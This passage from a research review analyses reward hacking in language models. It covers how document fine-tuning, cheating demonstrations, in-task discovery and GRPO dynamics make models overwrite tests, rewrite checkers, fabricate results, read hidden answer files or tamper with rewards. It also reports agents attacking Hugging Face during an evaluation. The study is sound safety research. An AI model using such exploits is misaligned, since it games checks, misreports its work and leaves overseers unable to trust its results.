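| Office tasks, largest model in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Office tasks, Claude Haiku base model | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Attempts to overwrite Python tests, Haiku | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

The pattern did not hold at every model size. The documents about a hacking Claude caused no increase in one model from the series, and the documents about an honest Claude caused no decrease in the smallest model.

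The two sets of documents make this experiment better controlled than a simple comparison with an untouched model. Training on documents made the models somewhat worse at writing correct Python, and a less capable model might hack the reward because it can't do the task properly. But neither this loss of skill nor exposure to the vocabulary of hacking can explain why hacking increased after training on one set and decreased after training on the other, so the content of the documents must have mattered.

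But the content was mainly about how Claude behaves and whether its training environments are secure. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of expectations about what an AI model does, and is weak evidence about the effect of learning a technique. In the grading test, comments in the code already gave the main fact a model would need to cheat.

Small changes like these could still affect a training run. Only the model trained on documents about a hacking Claude successfully overwrote the tests, and it did so in 0.03 percent of its attempts. At that rate, a run would have an even chance of sampling a successful overwrite within about 2,300 rollouts. But when Hu, Wright and colleagues followed the documents with more realistic training as an assistant, overwriting fell to zero or close to it. Knowledge from pretraining may likewise lose much of its influence on behaviour before developers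 start training on a flawed reward.

The team ran one small test with such a reward, using a grader that accepted both honest and hacking solutions to the office tasks. All the models hacked more after this training, including the one that had seen no documents. The documents about a hacking Claude had a clearer effect on the models' written reasoning, which mentioned maximizing reward far more often. So models in this environment did not need added knowledge to hack. The experiments with programming exploits largely did not test whether models could hack without it.

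*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) more clearly indicates that the tone of the documents matters. Jose and Stastny used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so a correct program could not pass. The prompt always described two exploits, with sample code for each. In some runs, the model had first been trained on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in a test.

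The model learned to hack faster and more reliably after reading the documents, and in nearly every such run it was hacking within 10 to 15 steps. Jose and Stastny attribute this to both the facts in the documents and their positive framing. The framing probably accounts for most of the effect, because the prompt already contained the relevant facts in every run, and the model expressed much more approval of reward hacking after reading the documents. If the prompt had not described the exploits, an observer could easily have attributed the whole effect to knowledge.

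### A few cheating examples among thousands of honest ones

The best-controlled evidence so far comes from demonstrations, in an environment where researchers can measure the true reward exactly. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) adapts a number game in which the model must combine several numbers into an expression that equals a target, using each number once. One file contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and a second contains the function that checks the expression. The model returns both files, so it can change either.

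The proxy reward is 1 if the returned checking function accepts the returned expression, and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original puzzle, and training never uses it. A response is a hack if it earns the proxy reward but not the true one. In one example, the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target was 57. A model that couldn't find a solution changed the target to 175, which is 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

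Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning alone. These runs served as a control because the models were given no added knowledge of exploits. The flaw was available to all eight, but only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit it. The other six got better at the puzzles instead.

The researchers then added distillation, a common stage in which developers fine-tune a model on worked solutions from a stronger one. The stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote about 16,000 solutions. It occasionally cheated when it couldn't solve a puzzle, although nobody had asked it to. The researchers kept every solution that earned the proxy reward, as a developer without access to the true reward would. Of the 15,599 solutions they kept, about 1.2 percent, or fewer than 200, were hacks.

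After fine-tuning, the models still hacked almost never. Reinforcement learning then had very different effects on the six that had previously stayed honest:

- Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B began hacking heavily, with rates that peaked at 80 to 90 percent during training. Qwen2.5-7B reached 96 percent in the final evaluation.
- Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B hacked at modest rates, below 20 percent, and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B did not hack heavily either.
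- Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout.

Fine-tuning on 15,599 solutions changes a model in many ways, so a comparison with reinforcement learning alone can't prove that the hacks in the data were responsible. Khalifa and colleagues therefore removed the hacks from the data for Qwen2.5-7B and repeated the training with the same puzzles, reward and procedure. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78 percent of the puzzles. The hacks had made up little more than 1 percent of the fine-tuning examples, but including them was enough to make the model hack the reward almost every time.

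This experiment is the most direct support for the claim that a reward's safety can depend on the optimizer's prior, but it used only one model and one simple environment. It isolates the effect of the demonstrations very well. However, the demonstrations both informed the model that it could change the checking function and trained it to write a particular cheating response after failing to find an answer, and the experiment does not separate these two effects.

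### Why Llama-3.1-8B resisted

Llama-3.1-8B, the exception, was also one of the four models in the Meta study, where it learned to hack both after reading documents and when the prompt described the exploits. It can evidently learn reward hacking, so its resistance must be related to the number game, the demonstrations or how the researchers trained it.

Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may be responsible, but they don't test this. A simpler possibility is that the model used the exploit too rarely after fine-tuning for training to reinforce it. Knowing exactly how often it used the exploit at that point would help decide between these explanations. A rate of one in a thousand would point to something in the model or its training that worked against the exploit after it was sampled, while a rate of one in ten million would mean the demonstrations had hardly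 changed its behaviour.

The smaller models mostly hacked less after distillation, but size is not a good explanation because the researchers also trained them differently. They updated all the weights of the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models. For the larger models, they kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones.

### How many examples does it take?

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the small models had resisted hacking only because they saw too few hacks. They built smaller datasets of 2,000 solutions each, replacing honest solutions with hacks until hacks made up 5, 10 or 20 percent. They then fine-tuned three models on these datasets and trained them by reinforcement learning. The table shows the approximate hacking rates at which the runs levelled off.

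| Model | 5% hacks | 10% and 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

Hacking also began latest in the runs with 5 percent hacks. All the Llama-3.2-3B runs ended with about the same rate of hacking, so for that model the share of hacks affected only how soon hacking began.

Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the proportion of hacks matters rather than their number, unlike in research on data poisoning, where a fixed number of bad examples was enough. Their test can't distinguish the two explanations because the dataset's size was fixed, so a larger proportion of hacks also meant a larger number of them (100, 200 and 400).

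Comparing their two experiments offers some support for their conclusion. Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20 percent of the time after seeing nearly 200 hacks among 15,599 solutions, but about 80 percent of the time after seeing 100 among 2,000. It had much less practice with honest solutions in the second experiment, which may be why the proportion matters. As the earlier formula for equal rewards implies, an exploit's prospects depend on its prior probability relative to that of an honest solution.

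The results for Qwen2.5-3B fit this explanation. After reinforcement learning alone, it hacked about 60 percent of the time. When it trained beforehand on 2,000 solutions, 5 percent of them hacks, the rate levelled off at about 19 percent. The honest solutions apparently discouraged hacking more than the hacks encouraged it. No version of the test used 2,000 honest solutions and no hacks, so the size of each effect is unknown. But the comparison is a reason not to assume that exposure to an exploit always makes a model more likely to use it.

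### What the demonstrations taught

The demonstrations also seem to have influenced which exploit the models used. The two models Khalifa and colleagues examined in detail settled on different exploits.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Reinforcement learning only | Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning |
| Hacks that changed the target | 100% | 0% |
| Hacks that changed the checking function | 0% | 100% |

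These figures are for each model's most likely responses, but random sampling gave almost the same result. Qwen2.5-7B had copied its teacher, o4-mini, whose hacks included rewriting the checking function so that it always returned True. Qwen2.5-3B had no teacher and found a different flaw. It still did arithmetic, then changed the target to match its result. That is a small change from an honest attempt, so a model could easily find it by chance.

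The table compares two different models, so some of the difference could be due to size or earlier training. Lyu and colleagues' experiments make it more credible that demonstrations matter, because changing how often each exploit appeared in the same model's fine-tuning data changed which one took over. Documents seem to give less control over which exploit a model favors, since the four models in the Meta study were given documents about the same three exploits and came to favor different ones.

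If demonstrations taught only a fact about the checking function, they should affect only tasks where that fact is useful. Khalifa and colleagues tested this by giving the trained models ordinary Python problems from the HumanEval benchmark, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. A language model classified each program that passed the visible tests as a hack or not, and its labels agreed reasonably well with human ones.

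| Model | Hacks before any of this training | Hacks after demonstrations and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |

In the number game, the models had learned to rewrite the checking function, but on HumanEval they mostly stored the answers to the visible tests. They had therefore learned something broader than one technique, closer to a habit of looking for the easiest way to pass. Qwen3-8B hacked only 3 percent of the time on HumanEval after seeing the demonstrations, and 17 percent after reinforcement learning, so in that model the habit spread mainly once training had rewarded it.

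To separate the effect of knowing about the exploit from the effect of practicing it, an experimenter could give one copy of Qwen2.5-7B documents explaining that it can rewrite the checking function, and give another copy the cheating demonstrations. The experimenter would adjust the amount of each until both copies used the exploit equally often before reinforcement learning. If both then began hacking at the same speed, that speed would depend on the baseline rate, not on how the model acquired it. If the copy with demonstrations hacked sooner, practice would have contributed something the baseline rate does not measure.

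## Exploits worked out during the task

A capable model can find an exploit without documents, hints or examples if it can explore its environment and reason about what it sees. In a task described in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small machine-learning model and report its performance. R1-Zero read the script that checks submissions and worked out that the script never opens the model file. It then made up plausible results and submitted them with an empty model file.

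R1-Zero's pretraining data probably included discussions of careless checking scripts. But the exploit depended on a detail of this particular script, which R1-Zero found by opening the script during the task.

### Planning in place of trial and error

Unlike an agent that learns purely by trial and error, one that plans can adopt a behaviour it has never tried, because it predicts what a sequence of actions will earn before taking any of them.

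Suppose developers can judge behaviour accurately, but only with a lot of work, such as careful human review. They review some attempts, train a reward model on the verdicts, and use its scores for everything else. The reward model is probably reliable for behaviour like the reviewed attempts, but it may badly overrate other behaviour. A trial-and-error learner tends to reach such errors gradually, so the reviewers have a chance to notice and correct the reward model. A planning agent could exploit an error straight away, through behaviour very different from anything the reviewers have seen. If its plan does serious harm the first time, the correction comes too late. The agent might also foresee the correction and act to prevent it.

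This argument assumes that the agent aims for the reward model's score and can predict it. An agent with no access to the reward model and no good idea of its errors cannot plan how to exploit them. Reward models may also become reliable enough on unfamiliar behaviour that the highest-scoring plans are good ones.

The earlier sampling formula still applies to a model that plans, because training can only reinforce an exploit that appears in a rollout. But a rollout now includes everything the model reads and writes before it acts. Suppose a model opens the checking script in half of its attempts, notices the flaw in a fifth of those, and exploits it a tenth of the time when it notices. The probability of the exploit is

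$$p = 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.01,$$

so the model has an even chance of using it within 69 attempts. The same model might have produced the exploit once in a billion attempts without reading the script. Opening the script and noticing the flaw don't need to earn any reward, unlike the intermediate steps that helped uninformed searches build up an exploit in stages.

### Shortcuts in ordinary computer work

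Thaman's benchmark measures how often models take shortcuts when an honest solution exists, unlike Zhong and colleagues' tests, which are impossible to pass honestly. The tasks involve processing data, searching server logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing records from several files. The model works in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with a command line and Python, and has 15 minutes per task. Its instructions don't mention cheating or monitoring. Software logs every command and file access, and fixed rules identify exploits in the logs. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms.

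In one log-searching task, OpenAI's o3 listed the contents of the task folder and found a file of precomputed answers that the instructions hadn't mentioned. It copied them with two commands, while solving the task honestly takes about eight. For models that show their reasoning, 72 percent of exploits came with an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was more efficient. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision, but these models evidently didn't find most of the exploits by accident.

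Thaman tested 13 models. The table shows exploit rates for six of them on the standard tasks and on versions that took more work to solve honestly but offered the same shortcuts.

| Model | Standard tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
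| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved nearly the same share of tasks, but only o3 exploited the standard tasks, so skill does not explain the difference. When each task depended on earlier results, exploits became much more common in chains of five. Thaman points out that the fifth step is the first whose result the model can't check for itself.

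The comparison between the two DeepSeek models matters most here because they share an architecture and pretraining data. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly by fine-tuning it on examples, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model. Both were pretrained on the same text about tests and cheating, so pretraining knowledge can't explain why one exploited the tasks over twenty times as often as the other.

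The confidence intervals correspond to about 2 exploits by V3 and 38 by R1-Zero, each in roughly 275 scored attempts. That gap is too large to be chance. Thaman also gives separate V3 rates of between 0.4 and 0.8 percent for the four kinds of task, but the sample is too small for rates that precise, since a single exploit in one kind of task would already put its rate above 1 percent.

Thaman acknowledges that the comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning, because all of the later training differed. The comparison also does not show what that training changed. R1-Zero may have become better at working out how a checker behaves, or more likely to use what it found. It may also have encountered flawed tests during its own reinforcement learning and learned to exploit them, in which case it had prior knowledge before the benchmark, acquired from rewards instead of text.

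### Does more reasoning lead to more exploits?

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, using eight settings, some unrelated to coding. In one, a model had to summarize several articles, but one of the files was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring script, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary of the missing article.

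In all four pairs, the model with additional training exploited the tasks more often than the earlier model, by 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was about 300 percent in coding settings and 43 percent elsewhere. Some of the increase reflects capability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough into a complicated task to cheat on it.

Changing how long a single model reasons is a cleaner test, because its weights, and therefore its stored knowledge, stay the same. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did this with six models. All six had higher exploit rates at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but for three of them the error ranges overlapped. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning led to less cheating. Two Claude models cheated at least as often with no reasoning as with a lot of it.

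These results don't support the idea that giving a model more time to think reliably leads it to cheat. They are less informative about whether more thinking helps a model find exploits, because the researchers deliberately made most exploits easy to carry out. In one setting, the prompt specified which wrong answer would score highly, so the model didn't need extra reasoning to discover it.

### Removing the clues

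Thaman also ran the benchmark in a hardened environment, with stricter checks on each step, protected scoring files, randomized intermediate results and less access to files. Across all models, the exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent, so the models had not needed the exploits to do well.

Restricting file access alone reduced exploits by 37 percent, which suggests that many of them depended on something the model found during the task. But removing a file of stored answers removes the exploit as well as the information that reveals it. A better test of whether the model discovers exploits during the task would leave the exploit in place and hide only the information that points to it, such as the source code of a flawed checker.

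### Planted flaws that no text describes

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted newly invented flaws in text-based games, including word puzzles, Sudoku and negotiations, so a model could not exploit them from memory. The model could explore a simulated file system alongside each game. In the single-player games, it might find a file containing the solution or source code with a bug. In the two-player games, it might find the opponent's private instructions or a way to insert text into the opponent's input. Because the researchers knew where every flaw was, their software could record each use automatically.

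One bug affected Wordle, a game in which the player guesses a five-letter word. If a guess was too short, the program filled in the missing letters from the secret word. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the code and worked out that a one-letter guess would expose the rest of the answer.

Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on 21 games, and every model exploited at least some of the bugs, from 8 percent of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 50 percent for Qwen 3.6 Plus. This is stronger evidence than Thaman's that models can find exploits without having read about them, but it has weaknesses. In at least one game, a comment in the source code drew attention to the bug. A weak player might also trigger a bug by mistake, for example by making an illegal move that the program accepts. Roth and colleagues concede that a model may sometimes open a solution file out of curiosity.

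In one experiment, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games. In many runs, the model played several games honestly before it found the solution file. Once it had used the file, it nearly always did so again. Roth and colleagues take the repetition as a sign that the cheating was deliberate, but memory could explain much of it, because after one success the model's memory includes the file's location and the fact that reading it works.

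A language model in training usually starts each rollout with no memory of the others, so an exploit it discovers in one rollout is lost unless a weight update makes that exploit more likely in later ones. An agent with lasting memory could carry an exploit from one task to the next without further training.

Two other models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, never used the solution file in the ten-game experiment. In a second Wordle experiment, both read the solution in every run when the prompt told them where it was, but neither ever did when they had to list a folder's contents to find it. They were evidently willing to use the answer but did not look for it. Not knowing the location may not be the whole explanation, because the prompt that gave it may also have made the file seem like a permitted resource.

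Both models did exploit bugs in the rest of the benchmark, Qwen in half of those runs and Kimi in 40 percent. When a model exploits nothing in one environment, the reason may therefore be only that it didn't look where the bug was.

Harder games generally led to more hacking. Roth and colleagues made Wordle harder by cutting the guesses from six to two, and made the other puzzles longer. A model that is likely to win honestly has little reason to search the file system, so difficulty may affect whether it discovers an exploit as well as whether it uses one.

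### The same gridworlds with and without language models

Both random searchers and language models have faced the flawed rewards in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small worlds made of square cells. One world is a boat race, a simplified version of CoastRunners, in which the boat earns 3 points whenever it moves clockwise onto an arrow tile. The designers want it to complete laps, but it can earn just as much by stepping back and forth on one tile. In another world, the agent should water tomatoes but is rewarded for tomatoes that look watered. It can make them all look watered by putting a bucket over its head.

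"AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017) trained small networks with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, for a million steps in each world. The agents explored largely through random moves and had no text to learn from. Both algorithms learned to go back and forth in the boat race and to use the bucket. These exploits, which are only a few moves away from ordinary behaviour, required no prior knowledge.

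In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the same worlds into text. The prompt showed the grid, identified the agent and listed the possible moves, but did not explain the goal or the rewards. They tested large models without training them on the task, then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning. The table gives approximate results for the boat race.

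| Model | Trained on the boat race? | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | No | 24 | 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 9 | 13 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | No | −20 | −9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and 14B | Yes | 22 | 0 |

GPT-5-mini sometimes fell into the back-and-forth loop without any training. In one episode it started looping after 36 moves and continued even though it wrote in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, given the same minimal instructions, completed laps. It apparently inferred the track's purpose from its layout, so a model's knowledge and reasoning can also lead it to do what the designers wanted.

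The smaller Qwen models scored poorly on both measures before training, and the gap appeared only afterwards. They learned the loop during reinforcement learning. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a lack of exploration. In their account, the models were competent enough to head for the nearest reward, so they settled on the loop before they ever sampled a full lap.

That may explain why the loop came first, but more exploration would not necessarily have fixed the problem. Under the 2017 rules, laps and loops earn the same proxy reward, so the reward does not favor replacing one with the other. This fits the table, where the trained models' loop earned almost as much as Qwen3-235B-Thinking's laps. A model that begins with laps might well keep doing them under the same flawed reward, though Çağatan and Zhao did not train such a model.

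Exploration is even less likely to help in a third world, where taking a shortcut loses 30 points only if a supervisor is present. Without a supervisor, the shortcut earns more than the safe route. When Çağatan and Zhao used prompts that encouraged exploration, the model still settled on the shortcut, but took longer to do so.

The nine-year comparison is suggestive but not controlled, because the agents differed in their networks, training methods and view of the grid. The gridworlds have also been public since 2017, so a language model could have recognized one even though the prompt did not name it. The comparison therefore can't separate reasoning from recall. But it does show that random exploration reached an exploit through training, and that a language model could fall into the same exploit without that training.

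### From simple gaming to reward tampering

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues found some early evidence that language models could extend one kind of cheating to another. They trained models on a sequence of environments that became progressively easier to game. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), some of these models then rewrote their own reward function in a new environment without being trained to do so, though in fewer than 1 percent of attempts. Retraining the models not to game the earlier environments did not eliminate the tampering, and neither did training them to be harmless.

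According to the 2026 assessment, the study is weak evidence about ordinary models because its curriculum was artificial and might never arise in practice. The result also does not show whether a model that had earned rewards for gaming several environments worked out how to tamper with the next one or had become generally more inclined to cheat.

Later evidence of hacking depends less on the artificial curriculum. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) reported that in-context reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback in its prompt, can make honest models hack. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models that had undergone their developers' own training rather than a curriculum designed to produce cheating. Thaman also recorded tampering as one of the main kinds of exploit for o3 and R1-Zero.

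In July 2026, OpenAI agents went beyond the limits of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding the scorer, not at stealing answers.

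### Does reasoning ability count as prior knowledge?

A model has its reasoning ability before training begins, and that ability affects which exploits it finds, so in a broad sense reasoning ability is part of the prior. But counting it as prior knowledge would mean counting almost everything else about the starting model, including its size and habits. The claim that hackability depends on prior knowledge would then mean little more than that different optimizers behave differently, and no experiment could contradict it.

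A narrower definition is more useful. Prior knowledge could mean information about an exploit, a scorer or the usual weaknesses of evaluations that a document could supply without making the model better at the honest task. Synthetic document finetuning comes close to a direct test of this. An experimenter would give the missing information to the model that hacks less and see whether the difference disappears:

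- If it does, the difference was one of knowledge.
- If the model still can't carry out the exploit when told to, it lacks the capability.
- If it can carry out the exploit when told to but otherwise rarely does, the difference is one of propensity.

By this definition, knowing that a Python testing tool automatically loads a certain file is prior knowledge, while being able to read an unfamiliar checker and find its flaw is capability. The expectation that answers are often in a nearby folder doesn't describe any particular exploit, but it also counts as prior knowledge because a document could state it.

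Whether an exploit counts as worked out during the task depends on what the model knew at the start of the attempt. If a model first finds the Wordle solution file in its fourth game and remembers it in the fifth, the exploit is prior knowledge in the fifth game. Weight updates during training can have a similar effect, so an exploit that one model worked out could become known to every model developed from it.

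Two changes to the environment could help distinguish recall from reasoning. One is to hide the tests and the checker while leaving their flaws in place. A model could still try an exploit it remembers, such as a Python object that compares equal to anything, but could no longer read the expected answers and store them. The other is to replace a familiar exploit with a new one of similar difficulty, as Roth and colleagues did when they planted bugs. If one model's advantage over another then disappears, it probably came from knowing the familiar exploit.

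The narrower claim is worth testing because it could be wrong. It predicts that prior knowledge matters little when any competent programmer could find the flaw by reading the available files, and much more when the flaw is in a tool the model cannot inspect. If so, removing descriptions of exploits from the training data would give some protection against flaws in such tools, but almost none against flaws that can be found in the files.

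## How training turns a rare exploit into the usual behaviour

A model usually uses an exploit only rarely at first, whether it remembers the exploit or works it out during a task. The exploit becomes the usual behaviour only if training reinforces those few uses, which depends largely on how the model's other attempts at the same task turn out.

### One hacked attempt in a group of sixteen

The advantage formula in *DeepSeek-R1* comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor trained a second network, about the size of the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The update makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response more likely if the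 advantage is positive and less likely if negative. A cap on each update and a KL penalty limit how far the policy moves.

GRPO does not identify which part of a response earned the reward, so if a rollout tries to solve a problem, gives up and overwrites the tests, all of it becomes more likely. The objective in *DeepSeekMath* also averages over the length of each response, so each token of a short exploit is reinforced more strongly than each token of a longer honest solution with the same advantage.

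Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the arithmetic for rewards of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If $k$ of $G$ attempts pass, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which gives

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

Suppose one attempt in a group of 16 passes by hacking the tests, and the other 15 are honest. The table shows how the results of the honest attempts affect how strongly training reinforces the hack.

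| Honest attempts that pass | Advantage of the hack | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 15 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 3 of 15 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 7 of 15 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 14 of 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 15 of 15 | 0 | no failures |

When all 15 honest attempts fail, the hack is the group's only success, and the update moves the policy towards it and away from the other attempts. When 14 of the 15 honest attempts pass, the update reinforces the hack only slightly, as much as it reinforces each of them, and its strongest effect is to discourage the one failure. When all 16 attempts pass, the group has no effect on the policy. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports this weakening effect in real training, where most advantages moved towards zero as accuracy rose.

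Dr. GRPO, a popular variant, does not divide by the standard deviation. The hack's advantage would then be 0.94 with no honest passes and 0.50 with seven, so it would still get the largest push when it is the only success, but by a smaller margin. DAPO, another popular variant, discards groups in which every attempt gets the same reward and samples other groups to replace them. This should give the model more chances to find an exploit on problems it cannot solve honestly.

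### Growth from a small share

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares GRPO to natural selection. A behaviour with an above-average advantage spreads, and it spreads faster when it is already fairly common, because more rollouts contain it. In the simplest case, a policy has two behaviours and the exploit's advantage exceeds the other's by a constant $s$. If $p$ is the exploit's share of responses and $p_0$ its share at the start, then

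$$\frac{dp}{dt} = s\,p(1-p), \qquad t_{50} = \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0},$$

where $t_{50}$ is the time until half of all responses use the exploit. Starting from 1 percent takes $4.6/s$, and starting from 0.1 percent takes $6.9/s$. Making the exploit ten times rarer therefore adds only about 50 percent to the time, while halving its advantage doubles it. The equation that *Rate or Fate?* derives for GRPO contains the factor $p(1-p)$ twice, so a very rare behaviour should start more slowly than this.

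Two behaviours are not enough when honest solutions also pass. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied a checker that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. They asked when the wrong ones make up a growing share, $q$, of everything it accepts. Their condition has the form

$$L + qD^2 > 0.$$

Here $D$ measures how much the update that favours hacks differs from the update that favours correct responses. $L$, which they call leakage, measures a side effect of learning to favour correct responses over rejected ones. It is positive if this learning also favours hacks over correct responses, and negative if it favours correct responses over hacks.

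A negative $L$ creates a threshold. If $L$ is $-0.05D^2$, hacks become rarer when they make up less than 5 percent of accepted responses and more common when they make up more. Consider an exploit that appears in 0.1 percent of responses. On a problem that the model solves honestly half the time, the exploit makes up 0.2 percent of accepted responses and would become rarer. On a problem that the model solves honestly once in 10,000 attempts, the exploit makes up 91 percent and would become more common. Moya and colleagues stress that the condition applies only at a given moment, because $L$ and $D$ change as the model learns. Still, it shows how training could suppress a rare exploit on one task and amplify the same exploit on another.

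### Overwriting the tests on LeetCode

An open-source environment from December 2025 provides a clear example of an exploit that began very rare and became more common. It uses medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. The prompt tells the model that a function called run_tests() will evaluate its solution, but not that the model can define its own run_tests(), which replaces the real one. A program can therefore earn full reward either by solving the problem or by including tests it is sure to pass.

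Before training, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of its responses. Training used GRPO, with 16 attempts per problem and 256 per step. In every observed run, hacks outnumbered correct solutions within about 80 to 100 steps. By the end, the model hacked 79 percent of the time, even though the evaluation used different names for the testing function.

By the earlier sampling formula, a rate of 0.09 percent means one attempt to hack every four or five steps, so the first attempt should have come early in those 80 to 100 steps. But the 0.09 percent includes failed attempts, which earn no reward, so the first rewarded hack may have come much later.

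*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a run in which the model could again rewrite the tests, and tried to in a large fraction of rollouts from the first step. Most of these attempts failed because the model wrote tests that its own solution could not pass. Between about steps 10 and 25, it went back to solving problems honestly, with little success on the harder ones. It then returned to rewriting the tests, using a different strategy that worked.

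The baseline rate of hack attempts was high in that run, but training at first lowered it. Reinforcement depends on how often the policy produces a hack that the scorer accepts.

### Planted keywords

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) avoids this complication with an exploit that cannot fail. The company trained Llama-3.2-1B to write short texts and added a bonus for any response that contained one arbitrary word. The prompt never mentioned the bonus. In the first set of runs, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run had a different bonus word.

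| Bonus word | Share of responses before training | Steps until half contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Above about 1 percent, each doubling of the baseline rate reduced the time needed by three to five steps. The simple growth formula predicts a constant reduction per doubling. Rarer words took longer than the formula predicts. Going from "midnight" to "ocean" added about 15 steps for each halving of the rate, and going from "copper" to "Tuesday" added more than 55. Prime Intellect attributes the delay to an early search phase. The slower start that *Rate or Fate?* derives for GRPO may also contribute.

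The three lowest rates are imprecise. All six percentages are multiples of 1/640, so they probably come from 640 responses. That would mean one response contained "Tuesday", two contained "copper" and three contained "ocean". With counts that small, the true rates could easily be in a different order.

Prime Intellect's conclusion that no level of rarity is safe, and that rare hacks are "just slow", holds for the words it tested. Even "Tuesday" appeared about once in 640 responses, or once every five steps at 128 responses per step. But a whole run produced only 12,800 responses, so an exploit with a baseline rate of one in a billion would almost certainly never have appeared.

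A keyword is also much easier to produce than most exploits in code. The model can add it almost anywhere in a story, and one word earns the bonus. Overwriting a test function takes several lines that have to work together, and a small mistake can lose the whole reward.

Even so, rewarding one word also changed how often the model used others. When the bonus word was "Tuesday", "iron" became more common by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. Prime Intellect suggests that the model had moved from fairy tales to adventure stories, where a weekday fits better. Such shifts are to be expected from an algorithm that reinforces whole responses.

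### Easy, hard and learnable tasks

In the other runs, the model had to follow detailed writing rules, such as using exactly five sentences and no commas. The bonus word was "silver". Prime Intellect kept the prompts and the bonus the same and changed only how it scored compliance with the rules.

| Scoring of the writing rules | Score for the rules during training | Steps until half contain "silver" |
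|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Must pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word spread most slowly when the model could still improve at the real task, possibly because of how GRPO scales rewards. Suppose one response in 16 contains the word and earns a bonus of 0.1. If all 16 score the same on the writing rules, the bonus is the only difference between them, and dividing by the standard deviation gives that response an advantage of 3.87, whatever the size of the bonus. If the scores for the rules vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the bonus adds only about 0.9 to the advantage.

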